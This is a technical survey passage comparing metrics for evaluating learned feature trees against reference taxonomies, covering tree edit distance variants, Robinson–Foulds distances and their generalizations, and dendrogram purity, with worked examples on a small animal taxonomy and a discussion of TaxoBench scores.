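The Zhang–Shasha algorithm takes time proportional to $m^2n^2$ in the worst case for trees of $m$ and $n$ nodes, but taxonomies are far from the worst case. In *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance*, Demaine, Mozes and colleagues (2007) restate the bound as $mn$ times one factor per tree, where each factor is at most the smaller of the tree's height and its number of leaves. For two trees the size of Peng and colleagues' species taxonomy (499 categories on six levels, plus a root), that is about 12 million steps (500 × 500 × 7 × 7), which an ordinary computer handles easily.

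Recent work has lowered the theoretical running time of tree edit distance. For two trees of $n$ nodes, Tai's algorithm took time proportional to $n^6$, Zhang and Shasha's $n^4$, and Demaine and colleagues' $n^3$. For unit costs, Nogler, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Weighted and Unweighted Tree Edit Distance and APSP Equivalence*, reached $n^{(3+\omega)/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\omega$ is the exponent of the fastest known method for multiplying matrices. Hu, Kociumaka and colleagues (2026), in *Tree Edit Distance*, put this at $n^{2.686}$. OpenAI's new matrix multiplication algorithm, which Shpilka (2026) describes in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, lowers it to $n^{2.625}$.

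Nogler and colleagues proved that when costs depend on labels, tree edit distance is as hard as finding the shortest route between every two points of a network (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP). Many researchers had expected APSP to need almost cubic time, but *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes $n^{2.9995}$ time. By the equivalence, weighted tree edit distance can also be solved in truly subcubic time, though the gain is too small to notice in practice.

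Two other results could matter for very large feature trees. If the distance is known to be at most $k$, Akmal and Jin's algorithm takes time proportional to $nk^2 \log n$, which is fast when the learned tree is close to the reference. Hu and colleagues approximate the distance in linear time, but their answer can be off by a factor that grows slowly with $n$, which is too inaccurate to distinguish two dictionaries that differ by a few edits.

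### Sibling order

All these algorithms assume ordered trees, but features have no left-to-right order. A feature's number in the dictionary is an arbitrary result of training, and the order of *dog* and *cat* in a list is also arbitrary.

The ordered distance still penalizes differences in sibling order. Suppose a learned tree is identical to the reference tree except that *bird* and everything under it comes before *mammal*. Matching the reference takes at least 14 edits, either by deleting the seven nodes of one branch and reinserting them on the other side or by relabelling all 14 nodes below the root. The learned tree therefore has a normalized distance of 14/30 = 0.467, three times that of the shallow tree, even though its hierarchy is perfect.

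The unordered distance drops the condition on siblings and requires only that surviving nodes keep the same ancestors and descendants among themselves. This makes it much harder to compute. In an ordered forest, the recursion only has to consider the last tree on each side. Without an order, deleting several nodes puts all their children into one pool, and an insertion can then group any subset of that pool under a new parent, so the number of possible groupings grows exponentially.

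The unordered problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Bille (2007), in *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings*, traces the proof to Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether you can pick sets from a list of three-element sets so that every element appears exactly once. This problem can be encoded as a pair of trees whose distance is small only when such a choice exists, so a fast algorithm for the distance would also solve Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Close approximation is also hard. According to *New and Improved Algorithms for Unordered Tree Inclusion* (2017), the difficulty remains when no node has more than two children, as in the reference tree here.

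The unordered distance can still be computed for small trees. *Improved Methods for Computing Distances between Unordered Trees Using Integer Programming* (2017) describes exact methods that use a general-purpose optimizer for the search. A cruder option is to list matched siblings in the taxonomy's order and run Zhang–Shasha. The result is never lower than the unordered distance, and the two are equal for the three example trees.

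### Matching level by level

The usual way to avoid this hardness is to forbid some edits. *Branch Decomposition-Independent Edit Distances for Merge Trees* (2022) compares several restricted versions, including one that Selkow proposed for ordered trees in 1977. Selkow's version allows only leaves to be inserted or deleted, so deleting a node requires deleting all its descendants.

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies a distance of this kind to taxonomies of research papers. The benchmark has 72 survey articles about language models, each with a taxonomy by its human authors, and 3,815 papers that those surveys cite. Language models organize the papers into category trees, and the distance measures how much these differ from the experts' trees, leaving out the papers themselves.

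The models invent their own category names, so exact matching would fail. The cost of relabelling is therefore one minus the similarity of the two names, where similarity is the cosine between their embeddings, with negative values set to zero. For nodes $u$ and $v$, the distance is

$$D(u,v) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(u,v) + \min_{\text{pairings}} \Big[ \sum_{(x,y)\ \text{paired}} D(x,y) + \sum_{z\ \text{left over}} |T_z| \Big].$$

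Each pairing matches children of $u$ with children of $v$. Every child of the node with fewer children gets a partner, and each leftover child $z$ adds $|T_z|$, the number of nodes in its subtree, to the distance. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total at each node, so sibling order has no effect and the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

If similarity is all-or-nothing (1 for identical names, 0 for all others), this distance is still 2 for the misplaced-leaf and incomplete trees. For the shallow tree, it rises from 4 to 16. Pairing the two *mammal* nodes adds nothing to the distance, but then their children have to be paired, and the reference has *carnivore* and *hoofed animal* where the shallow tree has four leaves.

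- Pairing *carnivore* with one of the leaves costs 1 for the relabelling and 2 for the reference's *dog* and *cat*, which have no partners: 3.
- Pairing *hoofed animal* with another leaf also costs 3.
- The two leaves left over in the shallow tree cost 1 each: 2.

That makes 8 for the mammals and 8 for the birds. Both the shallow tree and the reference tree contain *dog*, but the calculation never compares the two nodes because they are on different levels. Graded similarity would reduce the total only to 14 if each middle node had a similarity of 0.5 to its leaf partner.

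A gap near the root increases the level-by-level distance more. Removing only *mammal* from the reference tree leaves *carnivore* and *hoofed animal* directly under *animal*. The ordinary distance is 1, the same as for a missing *robin*, but the level-by-level distance is 10 because everything in the mammal branch is one level too high.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure a constrained edit distance, but it is stricter than the usual distance of that name, which allows deleting a middle node and requires only that separate subtrees correspond to separate subtrees. The shallow tree's distance is 12 under the usual definition. Three reasonable definitions therefore give 4, 12 and 16 for the same tree, so anyone reporting a tree edit distance needs to specify which one they used.

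### What TaxoBench measured

Zhang and colleagues divide their distance by the total number of nodes. They need to because their surveys differ in size. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the raw distance averaged 30.3 on surveys with fewer than 40 papers and 59.3 on those with more than 80.

In one setting, each model received exactly the papers that the experts had organized. At their lowest reasoning effort, seven models had normalized distances between 74.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 79.1% (Grok 4). Their trees averaged 3.0 to 3.6 levels, compared with 4.86 for the experts' trees. Some of the distance probably comes from the missing levels alone, since the shallow tree, which contains no false statement about any animal, would have a normalized distance of 16/26, or 62%.

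In the other setting, seven research agents had to find the papers themselves. The best agent found only 21% of the papers the experts cited. The agents' normalized distances, 72.8% to 83.9%, were still about the same as those of the models that had all the papers. Grok's agent found 13%, yet its trees were closer to the expert trees than those of any of the seven models above. The measure compares only category names and their arrangement, so a system can score fairly well while missing most of the papers.

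Tree size seems to affect the distance even after normalization. Dividing each agent's average raw distance by its average normalized distance gives a rough combined size for the two trees. That size is about 37 nodes for Grok, which had the lowest normalized distance, and about 68 for Perplexity, which had the highest. The formula favours small trees because a pair of completely unrelated nodes adds 1 to the raw distance and 2 to the denominator, whereas a leftover node adds 1 to each.

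Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to build taxonomies for ten of the surveys. On average, the models' trees were 2.4 times as far from the experts' trees as the two people's trees were from each other. This is their most useful result for interpreting the scores, because it shows roughly how much two competent people disagree. The models ranked in the same order with three different embedding models, so the ranking does not depend on how one embedding model measures similarity.

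### Moved subtrees

Standard tree edit distance has no operation for moving a subtree. Relocating one with $k$ nodes requires deleting each node and reinserting it elsewhere, which takes $2k$ edits. If a learned tree puts *carnivore*, with its children *dog* and *cat*, under *bird*, only the link from *carnivore* to its parent is wrong, but fixing it takes 6 edits.

Sometimes fewer edits are enough. If sibling order is ignored, one can delete *mammal* and *bird*, which leaves all four middle nodes directly under *animal*, and then reinsert each above the correct nodes, for a total of 4 edits. In general, the unordered distance depends on the smaller of the subtree and the chain of nodes between its old and new places. The level-by-level distance does not allow this shortcut, so it requires 6 edits.

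Relabelling can also reduce the cost of a move. If *dog* and *eagle* trade places, so that *eagle* is under *carnivore* and *dog* is under *raptor*, two relabellings repair this swapped tree at a cost of 2. The swapped tree has two leaves in the wrong place but scores the same as the misplaced-leaf tree, which has one. Zhang and colleagues state that reattaching a subtree of $k$ nodes always costs at least $2k$ in their measure, but their example of two leaves that trade places contradicts this, because relabelling both leaves costs less than 2 whenever the two names are at all similar.

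### How the costs set the ranking

Unit costs are a convention, and other costs can reverse the ranking. *Natural Language Inference for Arabic Using Extended Tree Edit Distance with Subtrees* (2014), which uses the distance to compare sentences, warns that changing the costs can drastically change its performance. In the table below, insertion adds a node that the taxonomy has and the learned tree lacks, and it always costs 1. Deletion removes a feature that the taxonomy does not have in that place.

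| Deletion | Relabelling | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first three rows vary only the ratio of deletion cost to relabelling cost. The swapped tree goes from best to joint worst, while the other trees' distances stay the same because relabelling cannot help repair them. When relabelling costs half as much as deletion, two misplaced leaves count as a smaller error than one. Raising the relabelling cost above 2 would change nothing, since deleting a node and inserting another would then cost less.

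The deletion cost alone determines whether the misplaced-leaf tree ranks above the incomplete tree. With a deletion cost of 0, the misplaced-leaf tree ranks first of the four. With a cost of 3, it ties with the shallow tree for last. An evaluator who considers wrong links worse than missing ones could justify a high deletion cost, but should set it before seeing the scores.

Unit costs also leave some meaningless features unpenalised. Suppose the incomplete tree had a meaningless feature under *hoofed animal*, where *horse* should be. Relabelling that feature as *horse* costs 1, the same as inserting *horse* if the feature were absent, so the feature adds nothing to the distance. If relabelling cost 2, the feature would add 1.

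A relabelling cost of 2 also makes the normalized score easier to interpret. If $e$ is the largest number of nodes that can stay in place with their names unchanged, the distance is $m + n - 2e$, and dividing by $m + n$ gives

$$1 - \frac{2e}{m+n}.$$

This distance is one minus an F1 score, with precision $e/m$ for a learned tree of $m$ nodes and recall $e/n$ for a taxonomy of $n$ nodes. The shallow tree keeps all 11 of its nodes, so its precision is 1, its recall is 11/15 and its distance is 1 − 22/26 = 0.154, as before.

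For partial matches with labelled inputs, one minus F1 is a natural relabelling cost. For the mammal feature that misses dogs, the cost is 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. With unit costs and a strict F1 cut-off of 0.9, it would be 1. Graded costs avoid a jump at the cut-off, but they combine missing nodes and imperfect matches in one total, so a distance of 2 could mean two missing nodes or about 14 slightly faulty features.

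Unmatched features are the biggest practical problem. Even if each of the 499 categories in the species taxonomy had a perfect feature in the right place, at least 130,573 of the 131,072 features in Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries would need deleting, and the normalized distance would be at least 0.99. Almost all of these features are unrelated to species, so the score would mostly measure how much the dictionary covers besides species. Giving deletions zero weight removes this penalty, but then a wrongly placed feature adds no more to the distance than a missing one. A better option is to drop features unrelated to the taxonomy's subject before the comparison and penalize any unmatched features that remain. The pruning rule then becomes part of the metric, as does the rule that reduces a feature graph to a tree, which is needed because tree edit distance allows each node only one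 parent.

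## Robinson–Foulds distance and its generalizations

Another way to compare two trees is to look at how they group their leaves. A node's cluster is the set of leaves below it, so in the reference tree the cluster of *mammal* is dog, cat, horse and cow. The Robinson–Foulds distance is the number of clusters that occur in one tree but not in the other:

$$d_{RF}(A,B) = |\mathcal{C}(A) \setminus \mathcal{C}(B)| + |\mathcal{C}(B) \setminus \mathcal{C}(A)|.$$

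Here $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the set of clusters in tree $A$, excluding single leaves and the full leaf set. Any two trees with the same leaves share these trivial clusters, so including them would not change the distance.

Robinson and Foulds published the distance in 1981 for comparing phylogenetic trees, which show how species or other lineages descend from common ancestors. *A generalized Robinson-Foulds distance for labeled trees* (Briand, Dessimoz and colleagues, 2020) describes it as still the most widely used measure in that field. Linguists also use it to compare family trees of languages.

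The table lists the clusters in the four example trees. Brackets mark clusters of a single leaf, which do not count.

| Node | Reference | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mammal* | dog, cat, horse, cow | same | cat, horse, cow | dog, cat, cow |
| *carnivore* | dog, cat | no node | (cat) | same |
| *hoofed animal* | horse, cow | no node | same | (cow) |
| *bird* | sparrow, robin, eagle, hawk | same | sparrow, robin, eagle, hawk, dog | sparrow, eagle, hawk |
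| *songbird* | sparrow, robin | no node | same | (sparrow) |
| *raptor* | eagle, hawk | no node | eagle, hawk, dog | same |

The distance is largest when the trees share no clusters, and it then equals the number of clusters in one tree plus the number in the other. Dividing by that sum gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Tree | Clusters | Shared | Only in learned tree | Only in reference | Distance | Divided by maximum |
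|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Incomplete, missing leaves counted | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Incomplete, reference cut to shared leaves | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/8 = 0 |

If the learned tree has $m$ clusters, the reference has $n$, and they share $s$, the normalized distance is $1 - 2s/(m+n)$. This is one minus the F1 score with precision $s/m$ and recall $s/n$, a connection *Spectral cluster supertree* also makes. The shallow tree has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The misplaced-leaf tree has the same recall but a precision of only 2/5.

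Tree edit distance ranked these two trees in the opposite order, at 4 and 2. The Robinson–Foulds distance is also an edit distance, as Robinson and Foulds originally defined it, but its edits only remove or add internal nodes, so no edit can move *dog* back under *carnivore*. Repairing the tree requires removing the three wrong clusters (*mammal*, *bird* and *raptor*) and then adding the four missing ones.

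### Speed and internal names

Clusters are sets, so sibling order has no effect, and there is no need for the hard search behind the unordered tree edit distance. Day's algorithm, published in the 1980s, computes the distance in time proportional to the size of the trees. It numbers the leaves in the order they appear in one tree, so each of that tree's clusters is a run of consecutive numbers. If dog is 1 and hawk is 8 in the reference tree, *mammal* is the run 1–4 and *raptor* is 7–8. To check whether a cluster in the other tree matches one of these runs, the algorithm needs only the cluster's smallest number, largest number and count. In the misplaced-leaf tree, the *mammal* cluster is the run 2–4, which is not a cluster in the reference, and the *raptor* cluster consists of 1, 7 and 8, which is not a run.

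Robinson–Foulds distance ignores the names of internal nodes, so only the leaves of a feature tree need a node matching. This avoids having to set a cut-off for whether a feature is close enough to *carnivore*, or break ties between candidates. However, it also means that the internal features can represent anything without affecting the distance. If the features for *mammal* and *bird* were swapped while the leaves stayed in place, the distance would still be 0, whereas tree edit distance would be 2. The meaningless feature that Cao and colleagues found, which co-activation made a parent of most other features, would add nothing to the distance if it were above all eight animals, because its cluster would be the full set.

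Some variants do use the names of internal nodes. *Phylogenetic tree distance computation over succinct representations* (2023) gives a version for trees with a unique label on every node. Briand and colleagues add a relabelling operation for trees whose internal nodes carry one of two labels, such as two kinds of evolutionary event. This makes the distance much harder to compute, because the shortest sequence of edits sometimes removes a cluster that both trees share. They therefore use an approximation that is at most twice the true distance.

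Robinson–Foulds distance also doesn't measure depth. A node with only one child has the same cluster as that child, so a learned tree could have a chain of five such nodes between *animal* and *mammal* without increasing its distance from the reference. This can matter in practice. *ndscape* (2026) compares three measures of similarity between binary trees that divide the classes of a classification problem step by step. Robinson–Foulds was the weakest in every setting, which fits its insensitivity to depth.

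### Missing leaves

The definition assumes that both trees have the same leaves. When they do not, the usual remedy is to prune both to the leaves they share. If the missing leaves count, the incomplete tree's distance is 6, which puts it in the middle of the ranking. Pruning removes *horse* and *robin* from the reference tree, leaving exactly the incomplete tree's clusters, so the distance drops to 0, a perfect score.

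Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The pruned distance shows whether the dictionary correctly arranges the concepts it has. It doesn't measure how many concepts are missing, and a tree with two leaves always gets 0. Anyone who prunes should therefore report both the distance and the number of leaves removed.

A third option, used in biology, is to add the missing leaves instead of removing the others. *Polynomial-time completion of phylogenetic tree sets* (2026) places them using other trees that contain them, on the grounds that pruning discards information. This makes sense when a species is missing because nobody sampled it. But a missing feature may be a real gap in the dictionary, and filling it in from the reference taxonomy would raise the score without improving the learned tree.

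Pruning removes the unrelated features that dominated the tree edit distance. It deletes leaves that have no counterpart in the other tree, and any internal feature with fewer than two shared leaves below it no longer affects the distance. Where the learned tree is more detailed than the taxonomy, it must first be cut off at the taxonomy's leaves. For example, if the learned tree has features for corgis and greyhounds below *dog*, removing them makes *dog* a leaf.

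### One moved leaf

A leaf belongs to the cluster of every node above it, so moving it changes every cluster on its old and new paths to the root, except those that contain both positions. An exact comparison treats each changed cluster as completely wrong, even if it differs from the right one by a single leaf.

The dog shows how this adds up. Suppose it leaves *carnivore* and lands a little further away each time:

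| New parent of *dog* | Robinson–Foulds distance | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| *mammal* | 1 | 2 |
| *animal* | 3 | 2 |
| *bird* | 5 | 2 |
| *raptor* | 7 | 2 |

It is reasonable that the distance grows with the length of the move, but less reasonable that it hardly depends on how many leaves move. Moving *carnivore* under *bird* with both dog and cat gives a distance of only 3, because {dog, cat} is still a cluster, while moving the dog alone gives 5.

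*The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric* (Böcker, Canzar and Klau, 2013) gives an extreme example with ten leaves. The first tree adds one leaf at a time, so its clusters are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on up to {1, …, 9}. In the second tree, leaf 1 has moved next to leaf 10, so the clusters are {1, 10}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and so on up to {2, …, 9}. Each tree has eight clusters and they have none in common, so the Robinson–Foulds distance is 16, the maximum for two rooted trees with ten leaves, even though removing leaf 1 would make the trees identical.

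A deep feature tree can have the same problem. If one chance co-activation puts a low-level feature on the wrong branch, a long chain of otherwise good clusters can fail to match the taxonomy. The tree's distance would then be hard to distinguish from that of a tree that shares no structure with the taxonomy.

### Credit for similar clusters

Böcker and colleagues' solution is to pair the clusters of one tree with similar clusters of the other. They measure similarity by the Jaccard index $J$, the same ratio as intersection over union, here applied to sets of leaves. A matched pair of clusters $Y$ and $Y'$ costs

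$$\delta_k(Y,Y') = 2 - 2\left(\frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y \cup Y'|}\right)^k,$$

and each unmatched cluster costs 1. The distance is the lowest total cost of any permitted matching. The exponent $k$ is at least 1, and larger values give less credit for partial overlap. Identical clusters cost 0. Clusters with no leaf in common cost 2, the same as leaving both unmatched, so as $k$ grows the measure approaches the ordinary Robinson–Foulds distance.

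With $k = 1$, the cheapest matching for the misplaced-leaf tree is:

| Reference cluster | Learned cluster | $J$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hoofed animal* | *hoofed animal* | 1 | 0 |
| *songbird* | *songbird* | 1 | 0 |
| *mammal* | *mammal* without dog | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| *bird* | *bird* with dog | 4/5 | 0.40 |
| *raptor* | *raptor* with dog | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| *carnivore* | unmatched | | 1 |

The misplaced-leaf tree's total is 2.57, down from 7. The shallow tree stays at 4, because its two clusters already matched the reference exactly and it has no others to pair with the four missing ones. So the misplaced-leaf tree now scores better than the shallow tree. The incomplete tree, with its missing leaves counted, falls from 6 to 3. The measure also separates the misplaced-leaf tree from the swapped tree, in which dog and eagle trade places. Both have a tree edit distance of 2, but the swapped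 tree scores 4.27 here.

However, the reversal depends on the exponent $k$. The misplaced-leaf tree scores 3.71 at $k = 2$, still ahead of the shallow tree, but falls behind at $k = 3$ with a score of 4.54. Dividing by the total number of clusters shifts the crossover to between $k = 4$ and $k = 5$. Nothing about sparse autoencoders favours one exponent over another, so a ranking that changes between $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ reflects the choice of exponent more than the dictionaries.

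Böcker and colleagues also restrict which clusters can be paired. If one matched cluster contains another in the first tree, its partner must contain the other's partner in the second, and if two matched clusters are disjoint, their partners must be too. They call such a matching arboreal. In the ten-leaf example, {1, 2} and {1, 10} share a leaf, and pairing them would lower the cost. But {1, 2} lies inside every other cluster of the first tree, while {1, 10} is disjoint from every other cluster of the second, so the rule forbids pairing them if any other clusters are paired. With $k = 1$, the distance in this example is about 4.66 out of 16 under the rule and 3.99 without it.

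The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing quickly without the rule, but with the rule, deciding whether a matching below a given cost exists is NP-complete. The proof uses a simpler cost than Jaccard, the number of leaves by which two clusters differ. Exact answers are still often practical for trees of moderate size. Böcker and colleagues used a general-purpose optimizer for 5,050 comparisons between trees of 150 green algae, and 85% finished with an exact answer within two minutes. The rule does matter on real trees. For one randomly chosen pair with a Robinson–Foulds distance of 52, unrestricted matching gave a distance of 25.8 but broke the rule 91 times. For the example trees here, the lowest-cost unrestricted matchings already obey the rule.

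### Weighting clusters by information

All these versions give every cluster the same weight, although some are much easier to match by chance. The cluster {dog, cat} appears in 1 in 13 of the binary trees with the eight animals as leaves, but the cluster of four mammals appears in only about 1 in 86. Smith, in *Information theoretic Generalized Robinson-Foulds metrics for comparing phylogenetic trees* (2020), converts these probabilities into bits by taking their negative base-2 logarithm. The dog-and-cat cluster has 3.70 bits and the mammal cluster has 6.42. By this measure, the shallow tree recovers 46% of the reference tree's information with a third of its clusters.

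Smith recommends a different quantity for general use, mutual clustering information. Suppose you draw a leaf at random and learn whether it belongs to the learned *mammal* cluster. How much does that tell you about whether it belongs to the reference one? For two clusters,

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each either "inside" or "outside". Smith's formulas are for trees without a root, so a rooted tree first needs a dummy leaf attached to its root, which makes nine leaves here. Three of the nine are in both the reference *mammal* cluster and the misplaced-leaf tree's version of it, one (the dog) is only in the reference cluster, and five are in neither. That gives 0.56 bits, compared with 0.99 for a perfect match.

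As in the Jaccard version, an optimal pairing of clusters maximizes the total. The clustering information distance is the average of the two trees' own totals minus the information they share.

| Tree | Own total | Shared with reference | Distance | Divided by average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.04 | 5.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.53 | 0.44 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 4.36 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 0.33 |

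The shallow tree scores slightly better on raw distance, but the misplaced-leaf tree scores clearly better after normalization. For cases where one tree counts as correct, Smith suggests a third calculation that subtracts the shared information from the correct tree's total alone. This suits a reference taxonomy well. The shallow tree then misses 3.06 of 5.04 bits and the misplaced-leaf tree misses 1.90. But false clusters no longer add to the distance, so a learned tree is penalized only for leaving clusters out.

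Smith's tests are good evidence against the original distance. Among 100,000 random trees with 11 leaves, 86% were at the maximum Robinson–Foulds distance from a reference tree, and the distance took only six different values. Only one of the trees was at the maximum clustering information distance. In another test, Smith simulated data on known trees with 50 leaves, then rebuilt the trees after deleting increasing amounts of the data. A good measure should place the tree built from poorer data further from the true tree. The clustering information distance did so in 650 of 1,000 comparisons and Robinson–Foulds in 410, counting ties as failures. When the data contained errors instead of gaps, the figures were 941 and 781.

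The case for information over Jaccard similarity is weaker, because the Jaccard versions with exponents of 2 and 4 did about as well on the same two tests, scoring 629 to 642 on the first and 929 to 965 on the second. And all the trees in Smith's comparison were binary, whereas taxonomies and feature trees often have nodes with many children.

### Trees of unequal resolution

Resolution is the amount of grouping in a tree. A binary tree has the most, and a flat tree, with every leaf directly under the root, has none. The Robinson–Foulds distance counts missing and false clusters equally, and a tree with little resolution has fewer clusters that could be false. A flat tree of the eight animals would have a distance of 6, lower than the misplaced-leaf tree's 7.

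The choice of denominator can make this worse. *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026), which scores a tree built from image embeddings of insects, gives $2n - 6$ as the maximum distance for unrooted binary trees with $n$ leaves. The rooted equivalent is $2n - 4$, which is 12 for the eight animals. Dividing by 12 would lower the shallow tree's score from 0.50 to 0.33 and the flat tree's from 1 to 0.50, even though neither tree has enough clusters to reach a distance of 12.

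Linguists met the same difficulty from the other side. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011), in *On the accuracy of language trees*, compared computed trees, which are binary, with the expert classification in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. The experts often leave a group undivided because they lack the information to split it. Every finer division in a computed tree then counts as an error, even if it is correct. Pompei and colleagues therefore count only contradictions. Two clusters contradict each other if they overlap and neither contains the other, because no tree could hold both. Their score is

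$$\frac{\text{clusters in the computed tree that contradict the reference}}{\text{clusters in the computed tree}}.$$

This measure is called the generalized Robinson–Foulds score, but it does not match similar clusters. For the best of the three tree-building methods, the average score ranged from 11% for language families in the Pacific to 30% for those in Eurasia. Random trees were also scored for comparison, because it is easier to agree with a coarse classification than with a fine one.

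This correction would help where a taxonomy is less detailed than the learned tree. The GBIF backbone has no node for reptiles, so a feature that groups turtles, crocodiles, lizards and snakes increases the ordinary distance. This grouping is compatible with the backbone, so it does not increase the corrected score. However, the correction does not penalize any division of a group that the reference leaves undivided. If the shallow tree were the reference, a learned cluster of dog and horse would score the same as one of dog and cat.

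A coarse learned tree compared with a fine taxonomy is the reverse case, and there the score is too generous. The shallow tree has no contradictory clusters and gets a perfect 0, while three of the misplaced-leaf tree's five clusters are contradictory, for a score of 0.6. Sorting the reference tree's clusters into three groups is more informative:

| Tree | Present | Absent but compatible | Contradicted |
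|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Misplaced-leaf | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Incomplete, reference cut to shared leaves | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The misplaced-leaf tree contradicts *mammal*, *carnivore* and *bird*. It also lacks *raptor*, but {eagle, hawk} would fit inside its cluster of eagle, hawk and dog. The ordinary distance counts the four clusters missing from the shallow tree the same as the four missing from the misplaced-leaf tree, although all four could be added to the shallow tree and only *raptor* could be added to the misplaced-leaf tree.

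Draganov and Skiena (2024), in *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, handled unequal resolution differently. They built binary trees of up to 81 Indo-European languages from the geometry of word embeddings and compared them with Ethnologue's much flatter tree, using the Jaccard and information-based distances among others. They then shuffled the leaf names of each computed tree 100,000 times and checked how often the shuffled copies were closer to the reference. Shuffling preserves a tree's shape, so a difference in resolution cannot explain why a tree scores better than its copies. In 484 of 864 combinations of settings and distances, the computed tree was closer to the reference than at least 95% of its copies.

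Linguists still correct for resolution, now mostly with quartet distances, which compare leaves four at a time. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) is one example. Features with several parents need other extensions. *Comparison of Tree-Child Phylogenetic Networks* (Cardona, Rosselló and Valiente, 2007) presents one that counts the paths from each node to each leaf.

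## Dendrogram purity

Dendrogram purity compares a tree with a list of classes instead of another tree. It finds the smallest branch of the learned tree that contains two members of the same class, then checks how much of that branch belongs to other classes. *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering* (Heller and Ghahramani, 2005) introduced it to score dendrograms, the trees that clustering algorithms build over data points.

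To calculate it, take two leaves of the same class, find the smallest subtree that contains both, and work out what share of its leaves belongs to that class. The purity is the average share over all such pairs:

$$DP = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \frac{|L_{ij} \cap C_i|}{|L_{ij}|}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs of different leaves with the same class, $L_{ij}$ is the set of leaves in the smallest subtree containing $i$ and $j$, and $C_i$ is the class of $i$. The score is 1 only if every class has a subtree to itself.

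Suppose the classes are mammals and birds. Each has four members and therefore six pairs. In the misplaced-leaf tree, where *dog* sits under *raptor*, the pairs score as follows:

| Pairs | Number | Smallest subtree | Share in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog with another mammal | 3 | *animal* | 4/8 |
| two mammals other than dog | 3 | *mammal* or *hoofed animal* | 1 |
| sparrow and robin | 1 | *songbird* | 1 |
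| eagle and hawk | 1 | *raptor*, with dog | 2/3 |
| a songbird and a raptor | 4 | *bird*, with dog | 4/5 |

The shares add up to 9.37, and dividing by 12 gives 0.78.

Heller and Ghahramani note that a single pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact value, so there is no need to list the pairs in a large tree. At each node, the number of leaves of each class below each child determines how many pairs meet there for the first time.

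### Cutting the taxonomy

The classes have to form a flat partition, with each leaf in exactly one class. A taxonomy has nested levels, so it must be cut at one of them. The reference tree can be cut into mammals and birds, or one level lower into carnivores, hoofed animals, songbirds and raptors.

| Cut | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
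| Four small groups | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Changing only the cut reverses the ranking of the first two trees. The shallow tree separates mammals from birds perfectly, but dog and cat meet only at *mammal*, where half the leaves are hoofed animals. The misplaced-leaf tree has one bad pair at the lower cut, dog and cat, which meet at the root and score 2/8. Averaging the two cuts does not show which tree is better, since both then score about 0.75.

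Dendrogram purity was meant to score a learned tree without cutting it. The older practice was to extract one flat clustering from the tree and score that, and the result depended heavily on the extraction method. *Supervised Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Linkage* (Yadav, Kobren and colleagues, 2019) scored the same trees both ways. On one set of publication records, two training methods had purities of 93.2% and 94.1%, but after a threshold turned their trees into flat clusters, their F1 scores were 81.0% and 74.8%, respectively. Purity avoids that threshold, but a taxonomy used as the reference must itself be cut into flat classes. The choice of cut matters just as much, so a single purity figure means little unless the cut is stated with it.

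### Which pairs count

Published definitions weight the pairs differently. Heller and Ghahramani draw a leaf at random and then another from the same class, so a class's weight is proportional to its size. Kobren, Monath and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Hierarchical Algorithm for Extreme Clustering*, draw uniformly from all same-class pairs, so a class's weight grows roughly with the square of its size. A class of 100 leaves then has 110 times the weight of a class of 10, compared with 10 times under Heller and Ghahramani's definition.

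The two versions agree when all classes are the same size, as in the table above. They can disagree about which tree is better when sizes differ. Suppose the labels are finer for birds than for mammals, so that the classes are mammals, songbirds and raptors:

| Weighting | Shallow | Misplaced-leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair equal | 0.875 | 0.771 |
| Leaf first, then partner | 0.750 | 0.792 |

Mammals account for six of the eight pairs but only four of the eight leaves. The shallow tree scores perfectly on mammals and poorly on the small bird groups, so it wins only when the score is weighted by pairs. Real taxonomies have very uneven groups, so the choice of weighting matters in practice.

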